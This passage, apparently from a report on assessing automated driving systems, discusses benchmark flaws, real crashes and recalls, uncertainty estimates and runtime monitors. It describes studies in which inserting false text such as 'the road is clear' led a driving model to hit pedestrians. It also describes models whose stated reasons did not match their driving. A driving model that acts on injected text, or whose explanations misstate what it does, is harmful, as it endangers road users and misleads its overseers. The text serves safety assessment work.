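Bench2Drive's comfort score had a similar fault. It counted comfortable seconds, and time spent stationary always counted as comfortable, so across eight models the score had a 0.97 correlation with time spent stationary. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Tests built from rare events

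Ordinary driving contains few hard moments, so average scores are a poor measure of how a system handles them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo's researchers built to fix this. In one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving logs, automatic filters found 6,888 miles that might contain something unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The published set, selected in this way, has 4,021 short segments, with events such as a falling scooter, a flock of birds on the road or a cyclist losing control.

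Because several responses may be acceptable, trained raters scored three possible paths for each event from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the score of the best-rated path it stays close to. At normal speeds, it counts as close after three seconds if it is within 1 metre to the side of the rated path, and beyond that the score falls steeply. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 6.3 at that point. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a path that turns right where every rated path turns left.

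The systems that Xu and colleagues describe in detail averaged between 7.54 and 7.99, with a model named Poutine scoring highest. A later system, from *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026), scored 7.74 on the same test. These averages are hard to interpret as safety evidence because a model scores at least 4 on every event, however badly it drives. A model that scores 8.4 in 90 events and drives badly enough to score 4 in another ten averages 7.96, the same as a model that scores 7.96 every time. An assessor therefore needs to know how many events scored 4 and to examine each one.

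The test is also open-loop, so it cannot show whether a car recovers from a poor first response. The raters had to pick a moment when the recorded car had already begun to react. Because the models receive the car's recent motion, some models may be continuing a manoeuvre that the original driver started. Rerunning the events from one second earlier could check this.

### When stated reasons and driving disagree

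Vision-language-action models can generate a written reason before they generate a path. The reason is useful evidence of whether the car understood the scene only if it affects the driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same image features, without the path depending on the text.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning affects the path it chooses. They used four models, with 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 driving events from another. They changed a model's own reasoning, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and had it choose a path again from the same images. They then subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the remainder with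 the effect of blanking out the cameras. In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION the average was about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an effect of about 16%. Those two models needed some text, but its meaning had little effect on their paths.

The researchers also checked whether unedited paths matched the model's stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. The difference may be exaggerated because the test checks which side the path ends on, and some of Alpamayo's statements describe small nudges around an obstacle. A car that nudges left on a road curving right still ends up on the right. Even so, Alpamayo's "left" and "right" paths ended only a centimetre apart in the median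 case, so its statements were almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber's AV Labs reported a more worrying result in *VLADriveBench*. They ran ORION and two Alpamayo models in CARLA, first comparing what each model said with how it drove, and then replacing its words. Of the three models, ORION's stated intentions best matched its speed changes. But when the researchers inserted a passage that made the car slow down, shuffling the passage's words into nonsense slowed the car practically as much, and repeating the single word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. ORION had apparently learned an accidental link between that word and slowing, much like the car that learned to stay still because it was still. Its stated intentions matched its driving because both responded to the same images.

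Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text, which created a different danger. With its own reasoning, the car stopped every time. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting the claim that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. A stopped car blocking the lane was obvious enough that the false claim made no difference.

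The two studies are compatible, since text can strongly influence speed while containing little information about sideways movement. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that CARLA's images differ from the real ones on which Nvidia trained Alpamayo. This difference probably made the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text, so the crash rate of four out of four is likely an upper limit.

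A model's explanations are worthless to an assessor as evidence if its actions don't depend on them, but if they do, a false explanation can cause a collision. Changing the text revealed a problem that comparing explanations with actions would have missed, since that comparison would have ranked ORION as the most trustworthy of the three models.

### Weather and unfamiliar places

Nguyen and colleagues ran every scenario in clear weather with no background traffic. This is sensible for isolating one cause, but the results don't show how the same models would perform in rain, glare or an unfamiliar city. These are cases of distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those in training.

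A single failure rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a detector meets 9,500 pedestrians in good conditions and misses 1% of them, and meets 500 in heavy rain at night and misses 20%. Overall, it misses 195 out of 10,000, or just under 2%, which is about a tenth of its miss rate in heavy rain at night. If the company then expands to a rainier city, the overall rate rises even though the software is the same.

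In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain in daylight or clear weather at night, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it. They applied the method to a detector of people, cars and bicycles, trained on a large set of road images, and found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled estimate did not show. Dividing the data this way leaves less for each combination, and the rare ones may contain only a handful of pedestrians.

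Testing in new places requires a similar separation of training and test data. If pictures of the same junction appear in both, a model can do well by memorizing the junction. WOD-E2E prevents this by including some cities only in its test set. An assessor can ask a developer to do the same and to report results for the unseen cities separately, rather than in an average dominated by familiar streets.

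### What a simulator can and cannot show

Simulation lets testers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which isn't possible on public roads. When a car fails in simulation, engineers can often check on a test track whether the real car fails too. A pass is harder to interpret, because it is only informative if the simulated sensors, vehicle and traffic are all close enough to the real ones.

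The CARLA simulator draws its scenes with a video-game engine. *LaWanle* (2026), which examines why leading models fail at simple turns, leaves out CARLA benchmarks because a model can adapt to the artificial images and the small number of scripted scenes. A model can also perform worse in CARLA than it would on real roads. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, Alpamayo-1.5 reported speed bumps and animals that were not there and got stuck in all four trials. An assessor can't tell from that result alone whether it would get stuck on a real street.

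Newer simulators rebuild scenes from real camera recordings and can show them from positions the original car never occupied. Their images look much more like the training data than those of older simulators. But the further the car strays from the recorded route, the less of each image is based on the recording, and compounding errors take the car far from that route.

Other road users are at least as difficult. In a replay, cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the ADS does. Wang and colleagues point out that an ADS that cuts in sharply can look safe because the car behind carries on, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. A replayed car may also run into the back of an ADS that has stopped where the recorded driver did not. Simulated cars that react to the ADS avoid both problems, but somebody has to program their reactions, and if they always yield, an aggressive ADS will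 look skilful.

Engineers check a simulator's credibility by repeating a sample of real tests in it. If a car needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet track but only 24 metres in the simulator, the simulated car will stop before reaching a child 26 metres away whom the real car would hit. Engineers can also give the recognition software real and simulated images of the same scene and compare what it detects in each. They can check simulated traffic by comparing the gaps drivers leave and how hard they brake with measurements from real roads.

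The scoring software needs checking too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort test used the wrong sampling rate and the wrong units for angles. Better graphics would not have revealed these errors. A sensor-blind driver like theirs is an easy check for any benchmark, because if it does well on a test, that test is not measuring whether a car can perceive its surroundings.

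Such checks cover only the conditions in which engineers made the comparison. A simulator that predicts braking distance on a dry track to within half a metre may still simulate very inaccurately what a camera sees through the spray behind a lorry.

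## Learning from failures on public roads

When a car fails on a public road, the traffic and weather are real. But the reason the car acted as it did is harder to find, because the event happens once and the company usually holds the data. One of the best-documented cases is still a death in 2018, for which federal investigators obtained the car's record of what its software had detected.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

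On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street away from any crosswalk. The software was driving at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry, lit road, and a test operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, replayed the car's data. The labels and forecasts below come from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The distances are approximate and are based on a steady speed of 45 mph.

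| Seconds before impact | Distance | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 113 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 105 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 84 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 78 m | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 76 to 54 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two forecasts |
| 2.6 | 52 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
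| 2.5 | 50 m | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 30 m | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 35 metres to stop, assuming the 0.3-second response time and dry-road braking used in earlier examples. The sensors therefore detected Herzberg at more than three times that distance, and for almost four seconds afterwards the car still had room to stop.

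The car didn't brake because its software kept forecasting that Herzberg would stay out of its way. Whenever the software changed the label it had given her, it discarded its record of her past positions. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 4 metres in three seconds, more than the width of a lane, so a few seconds of positions would have shown an object heading across the road. With only one position, the software treated her as stationary. If it then labelled her a vehicle or bicycle in a lane and the label lasted a moment, it predicted that she would travel along that lane. The forecast switched between these two errors until she was almost in front of the car.

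The software assigned no goal, such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their movement from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Smart Cities Dive's summary of the finding, that the car was not programmed to react to jaywalkers, is therefore slightly too strong. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it didn't make even that weaker prediction for her.

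The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary violent braking. After that, if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, whereas full braking 0.3 seconds after the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 28 mph.

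Two other protections were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove, and the operator was looking down towards a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

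A scenario list drawn from the ODD could have exposed the fault much earlier. Uber's test conditions included urban roads at night at up to 45 mph, where people cross between junctions. Testers could have pulled a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track. They could also have fed the prediction software a steadily moving object, changed its label every half second and checked that the forecast stayed the same. Testers don't need to know how the neural networks work to run this second test.

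Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported. She was about 80 metres away at that point, which left ample room to stop. But engineers who know exactly which crash they have to prevent can usually prevent it in a replay, so the result is weak evidence that the software would brake in time for a wheelchair user or someone pushing a shopping trolley.

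### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Five months later, its cars started driving into construction zones. The spring dates below come from Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually means the cars get new software or new limits on where they drive, without having to go back to a workshop.

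| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put mitigations in place. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo halts driverless freeway trips the next day. |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. |
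| 25 June | Cars with new software begin returning to freeways. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, by the California DMV's account. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changes its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
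| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no final fix yet. |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the summer return to July, but Waymo says it began on 25 June. The autumn totals come from the second recall filing, as quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

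In April the cars missed signs at the entrance to a planned closure, a risk that better information about scheduled roadworks could reduce. In May the cars were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones from the open lane beside the works. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance as the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

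In its recall filing, Waymo attributed the May incidents to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The second fault is a recognition problem, which better training data might solve, but a car that recognises the zone and enters it to get away from something else has a planning problem.

An invented example shows why the second fault is hard to repair. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 8 to staying behind a stalled lorry and 5 to passing between two cones. The car drives between the cones, even if its cameras have detected all of them. Raising the cone penalty to 10 corrects this case, but the car would still enter the roadworks to avoid a hazard with a penalty of 12. An absolute ban on crossing cones would remove the trade-off, but it would also stop the car from following a police officer's signal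 to drive through a gap in them.

Testers can separate recognition faults from priority faults with the method used for school buses. They test recognition by varying the cones, signs and light on an otherwise empty road, and priorities by leaving the cones in plain view and varying the hazard in the open lane. A developer that ran only the recognition tests might reasonably conclude that its cars could handle construction zones, even if their priorities were wrong.

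Waymo's June software addressed both explanations. According to the filing, it improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. These changes were much broader than April's, but cars still entered closed lanes at least 11 times between 1 October and 9 November.

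Public accounts of the November incidents are not fully consistent. Kelety reported that the DMV's spokesperson dated the three-car incursion near Burlingame to 5 November. The recall filing describes three cars entering coned-off lanes on 9 November. There may have been two such incidents, or one with conflicting dates. Only an incident on 9 November would show that the software change of 6 November had failed to prevent another.

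The Interstate 280 incident involved a traffic break rather than cones. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, for instance while somebody clears debris. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder to overtake, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. The published accounts don't include how the software had labelled the patrol cars, but the car treated them as slow traffic it could pass rather than as an instruction to stay back.

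The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes the improvement only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone. It might not apply during a traffic break on an open freeway. A paired test could use the same patrol car twice, first driving slowly in one lane and then weaving across all of them.

California's DMV told KQED that the recurring incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). It added that the incursions happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Before the ban ends, Waymo must provide evidence that covers emergency vehicles and other road situations as well as construction zones.

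The state had prepared for such a decision with rules approved on 28 April 2026. They let the DMV restrict an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A regulator that can only do nothing or shut down a whole service may hesitate to act on a fault that affects one kind of road. A targeted restriction lets it remove that kind of road from the ODD and leave the rest of the service running. The same rules require developers to prepare a safety case and let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation.

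Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update for this on 6 November. As with school-bus lamps, a car must not treat losing sight of a signal as permission to go.

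### How serious were the incursions?

Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. How serious 11 incursions in 40 days is depends on how many freeway closures the cars met. The incursions are a tiny number compared with all the trips the cars made, but most trips never come near a closed freeway lane. If the cars met 100,000 closures in that period, they entered about one in 9,000, but if they met 1,000, they entered about one in 90, which would be alarming. Waymo could estimate the number of closures from its driving logs, and the DMV has good reason to ask for it.

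The absence of collisions in 11 incursions is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 11. The true risk may be far lower, since road crews often work behind barriers or some distance from the entrance. A regulator who waited for the first injury before acting would leave construction workers exposed to a risk of unknown size.

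The safety researcher Philip Koopman thinks the underlying problem is Waymo's reliance on quick fixes. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued in June that the company had kept operating after hurried fixes to how its cars handled flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones, and that more incidents had followed each time. He also objected that recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he conceded that this doesn't prove the publicity caused them.

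In Waymo's favour, it restricted freeway driving in April and stopped it the day after the May incidents, a month before the recall. But the autumn incursions considerably strengthen Koopman's case, because by then Waymo had had time for a proper repair. Koopman also suggests that end-to-end learning may make such faults harder to fix. That remains an open question, because the filings don't identify which part of the software went wrong, and a hand-written planner with badly chosen penalties could fail in the same way.

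### Flooded roads and poor visibility

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The detection was useful, but the response was wrong because slowing down only delays the moment when a car loses control in deep water.

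Stopping has risks too, especially on a fast road with traffic behind, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would be a nuisance. The specification therefore has to cover the case where the car detects water but can't measure its depth. A developer could test this with stretches of water that look identical but have different depths. If the car can't distinguish them, it has to treat them all as deep, or approach slowly enough to stop and find another route.

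As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD. On the day of the incident it changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. Such restrictions depend on predicting which streets will flood, but a blocked drain can flood a street that no map marks as risky.

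Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving can detect when visibility has become too poor and respond appropriately. It opened the investigation after four reported crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which a human driver has to supervise.

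Each of those crashes may involve a system that failed to detect its own reduced visibility, a driver who failed to step in, or both. The crash count doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it can't be compared directly with the record of a driverless taxi, which has no driver to correct it. An assessor could instead dim or fog the camera images by known amounts, then record when the system first warns the driver and how many seconds remain before the car reaches something the system can't detect.

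### The child between the queued cars

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the collision. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

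Unlike Herzberg, the girl was hidden until moments before the impact. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car mislabelled her or delayed braking. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a much worse injury.

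But Waymo's comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, which leaves out the possibility that a careful person would already have been going slower. Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation and asked whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school during drop-off. There were plenty of clues that caution was needed, since the car had just let out a passenger in front of the school and was passing a line of stationary cars at the time of day when children get out of them.

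A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Assuming the same 0.3-second response and dry-road braking as before, a car slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph would travel about 5.9 metres after the child appeared. From 15 mph it would have stopped in about 5.2 metres, before reaching her, and from 10 mph in less than 3 metres. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl came from the car's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its path, and a car arriving a little later might have missed her even without stopping.

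These figures assume that she would have appeared at the same distance and that the car braked as hard as in the example, which the NTSB has not yet established. Waymo's defenders can also point out that the car was driving 8 mph below the limit, and that many human drivers would have been going faster. But a comparison with a careful driver outside a school has to include the choice of speed. Testers can examine that choice without a child in the scene by comparing how fast the car passes the same queue at drop-off time and on a Sunday.

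### What the cases have in common, and what the records leave out

In Tempe, in San Antonio and in the collision involving the traffic officer, the car had detected what mattered before it acted dangerously, so better cameras alone would not have solved the problem. Uber's software lost track of where Herzberg had been, and Waymo's apparently lost an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight. Testers can check any system for this kind of information loss by hiding an object for a second, or changing its label, and seeing whether the car still acts on the earlier information.

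The cases also show how narrowly a company can define what went wrong. If it defines April's problem as "missed ramp signs", the cones on the main carriageway in May look like a new problem. A wider definition, "enters places where people are working", covers both cases, as well as lanes closed with barrels or by a row of parked trucks. Engineers can widen the definition by asking what a driver would need to understand to avoid all of these errors. The wider definition takes longer to test, so a company that wants its freeway service back has a reason to prefer the narrow one.

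Outsiders can establish much less about the Waymo incidents than about Tempe. The NTSB published the sequence of labels and forecasts that the Tempe car's software produced, so anyone can see that the car failed to predict Herzberg's path long before it failed to brake. For the freeway incursions, the public has only the company's short description, which lists two possible causes joined by "and/or" without matching them to individual cars. One car may have failed to detect the cones while another detected them and crossed anyway.

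These accounts lose detail when other people copy them. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, attributes the 13 spring incursions to a failure to recognise closure controls and omits the possibility that the cars had the wrong priorities. It also groups all 13 in one record, so a count of records would show one event, but could show 13 for another company if the editors had entered its incidents separately.

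Whether the public learns of a failure depends partly on whether someone films it. A passenger filmed the drive through the works in May, and the traffic-break video spread widely before the DMV's order became public. When a car with nobody aboard enters an empty work zone at three in the morning, the only record is in the company's logs. A city may have many published incidents because its cars are worse or because more passengers film them.

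Even complete logs don't show which cause of a crash matters most. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed a distracted operator, a company's weak safety culture, a pedestrian's unsafe crossing and a state's poor oversight, and changing any one of them might have saved Herzberg. An engineer will concentrate on how the software discarded tracking history, which is not on that list, because engineers can fix it.

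Replaying an incident with one detail changed gives better evidence about the software than rereading the report. For the Bay Area incursions, Waymo could rerun each approach with the other hazard removed. If the car then stays in its lane, the software probably prioritized the hazards wrongly. If it still drives through the cones, a recognition failure is more likely. An assessor judging the next repair should ask for these results for each car, along with logs of what it had detected before it crossed the line.

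## Testing whether the system knows when it is unsure

In the last seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. A human driver who couldn't make out what was ahead would probably have slowed down, but the car drove on. A good uncertainty estimate would have produced a warning from those changes. To judge such an estimate, an assessor has to find out what it measures and then compare it with how often the system is wrong.

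### Where uncertainty estimates come from

A recognition network usually attaches a probability to each label, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian". The network learns to assign these probabilities during training, and they can be high even for objects that were not in the training data. Developers therefore look for other signs of uncertainty.

Disagreement between networks is one sign that a system is unsure. A developer can build an ensemble by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose five of them forecast how far a pedestrian will be inside the car's lane in two seconds, with negative values meaning outside it. If the forecasts are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, the average is 0.5 and the spread (standard deviation) is 0.06. If they are −2.0, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0 metres, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is 1.7, so the car should give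 that average little weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats this kind of spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because networks reach different solutions where the data allow more than one.

Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network. The software runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), developers can add dropout sampling to a network they have already trained, but the uncertainty estimate is coarse and depends on how many units they switch off.

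*neuralGAM* (2025), which describes a statistics package, compares the computing time of dropout and ensembles. If training takes time $T$ and one run takes time $P$, training and 150 dropout runs take about $T + 150P$, while an ensemble of ten takes $10T + 10P$. Dropout usually takes less time overall because training takes so much longer than a run. But a car must do its runs while moving. If each takes 10 milliseconds, 50 runs in a row take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Ten networks running side by side would need only 10 milliseconds but ten times the computing hardware.

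Studies outside driving differ on which method gives better uncertainty estimates. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on medical images, cites earlier work in which ensembles gave more trustworthy probabilities than single networks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which used networks to predict the results of bumper crash simulations, a ten-network ensemble was more accurate than dropout (2.89% average error against 4.50%), but its uncertainty estimates were much too low, while dropout's were not. An assessor therefore can't accept an uncertainty estimate just because the method that produced it has a good reputation.

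Both methods also leave out most aleatoric uncertainty. Five well-trained networks may all give a 2% chance that a child will step out from behind a van. The spread between their predictions is then tiny, but the car still has to slow down.

A novelty detector compares the current input with the training data. One common type compresses each camera image and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error indicates a scene unlike those it was trained on. This adds fairly little computation, since it takes one extra network run once per image, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than danger. It could flag a carnival float parked harmlessly at the kerb and miss a line of ordinary cones across a lane, because the cones may look very much like the training images.

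### Monitors that look for contradictions

A runtime monitor watches the driving system while it runs and signals when the vehicle should not rely on its output. It can use any of the estimates above. Other monitors look for contradictions, for example between sensors. If lidar detects something solid 30 metres ahead and the camera software classifies the road as empty, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs little computing but requires two kinds of sensor that fail for different reasons. Dense fog can blind both at once, and a cloud of steam can cause a false alarm because lidar detects it as an object.

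A monitor can also compare the system's outputs over time, for instance by counting label changes like those in Tempe.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) argue that errors spreading between modules can cause a collision even when no single input or module looks abnormal. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. They tested it in CARLA on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Each check took 2.49 milliseconds, and the median warning time was 4.2 seconds in one setting and 2.8 seconds in the other. With false alarms fixed at 5% of safe frames, the monitor caught up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best earlier monitor. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate still averages one false alarm every two seconds, although in practice they would probably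 come in bursts.

Some monitors read a network's internal signals, on the theory that problems show up there before they reach the output. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, one of the end-to-end models in the Bench2Drive experiments. Each monitor's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor using internal signals scored 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, driving command and planned path scored 0.924. "Failure" here meant a plan far from the human driver's path, but the second monitor also scored higher under many other definitions. Outside assessors may therefore be able to build a strong monitor without access to a company's network internals.

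A language model can also act as the monitor. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had language models check whether the path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 matched the manoeuvre it had stated in words. A bend in the road can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, so the researchers also supplied the path's position relative to the lane. This raised the four models' scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, on a scale that combines missed cases with false alarms and where 1 is perfect. Mismatches were a useful warning, as 27% of the paths that contradicted their stated reason were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched.

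These results cover only 100 of the 150 cases the researchers collected. They had already removed the other 50 by hand because the stated reason was itself faulty, usually describing something that wasn't in the scene. Nobody does that sorting on the road, so the monitor would also have to compare paths with false descriptions. A language model also needs far more computing than a monitor like EvoEye.

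### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where it gives 80% confidence. The table shows invented results for 2,000 decisions. The last two columns assume that the car abstains (does not act on the system's answer) whenever confidence is below the level in that row.

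| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Actual accuracy | Share of decisions abstained | Error rate when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 124 | 62% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 80% | 300 | 231 | 77% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 500 | 455 | 91% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 50% | 5.0% |

The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of decisions, is 3.65 percentage points. At 99% confidence, however, the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions when it should make 10. A developer might still present the average as a good result. An assessor should look hardest at the most confident row, because the car acts on those decisions without hesitation.

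The last two columns show how the error rate changes as the system abstains more often. Abstaining from a quarter of all decisions roughly halves the error rate, while abstaining from half lowers it only a little further. A system that perfectly ranked its decisions by how likely they were to be wrong would remove all 240 errors by abstaining from 12% of decisions. Developers can choose to report only a flattering point on this trade-off curve, so an assessor should ask for the whole curve.

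Good calibration alone doesn't make a confidence estimate useful. A system that is right 88% of the time and always states 88% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding when to abstain.

General-purpose vision-language models can be very poorly calibrated as driving monitors. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew planned paths onto front-camera images from the CARLA simulator and asked two models, Qwen and Cosmos, whether each path was safe. In 2,489 of the test images, following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Qwen flagged 4.6% of these and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. The researchers then tried a more cautious rule, which would be the natural choice if the models' scores were well calibrated. The target was to flag 90% of these images, but the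 rule flagged 20.1% with Qwen and 78.1% with Cosmos.

### Estimates that depend on conditions

A detector that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated in fog. The detector that Herd and colleagues examined found 65% of the 24,650 people in its test images, and the same share in clear daylight, but it found 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method starts each estimate as if the detector had already found one person and missed one. For fog at dawn or dusk, this gives $(5+1)/(22+2) = 25\%$, with an uncertainty of $2/24$, or about 8%. For clear daylight, with 4,242 people, the uncertainty is 0.05%.

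The starting assumption keeps the method from drawing absurd conclusions from tiny samples. For example, the test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain count would give a success rate of zero, while the method gives 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, which indicates that more data is needed.

Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn or dusk as a condition that needs more testing rather than as a known weakness, which seems too generous. A standard calculation from 5 out of 22 puts the true rate between roughly 10% and 43%, well below 65%. The range would be wider if the 22 people came from only a few images, as they may have, but a developer would still need a strong reason to let the car keep driving in those conditions while waiting for more data.

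The method also depends on recording the conditions correctly. When the researchers deliberately filed some clear-day results under fog, the estimate for fog rose. A small amount of misfiled data was enough to raise it because there was so little real fog data to offset it.

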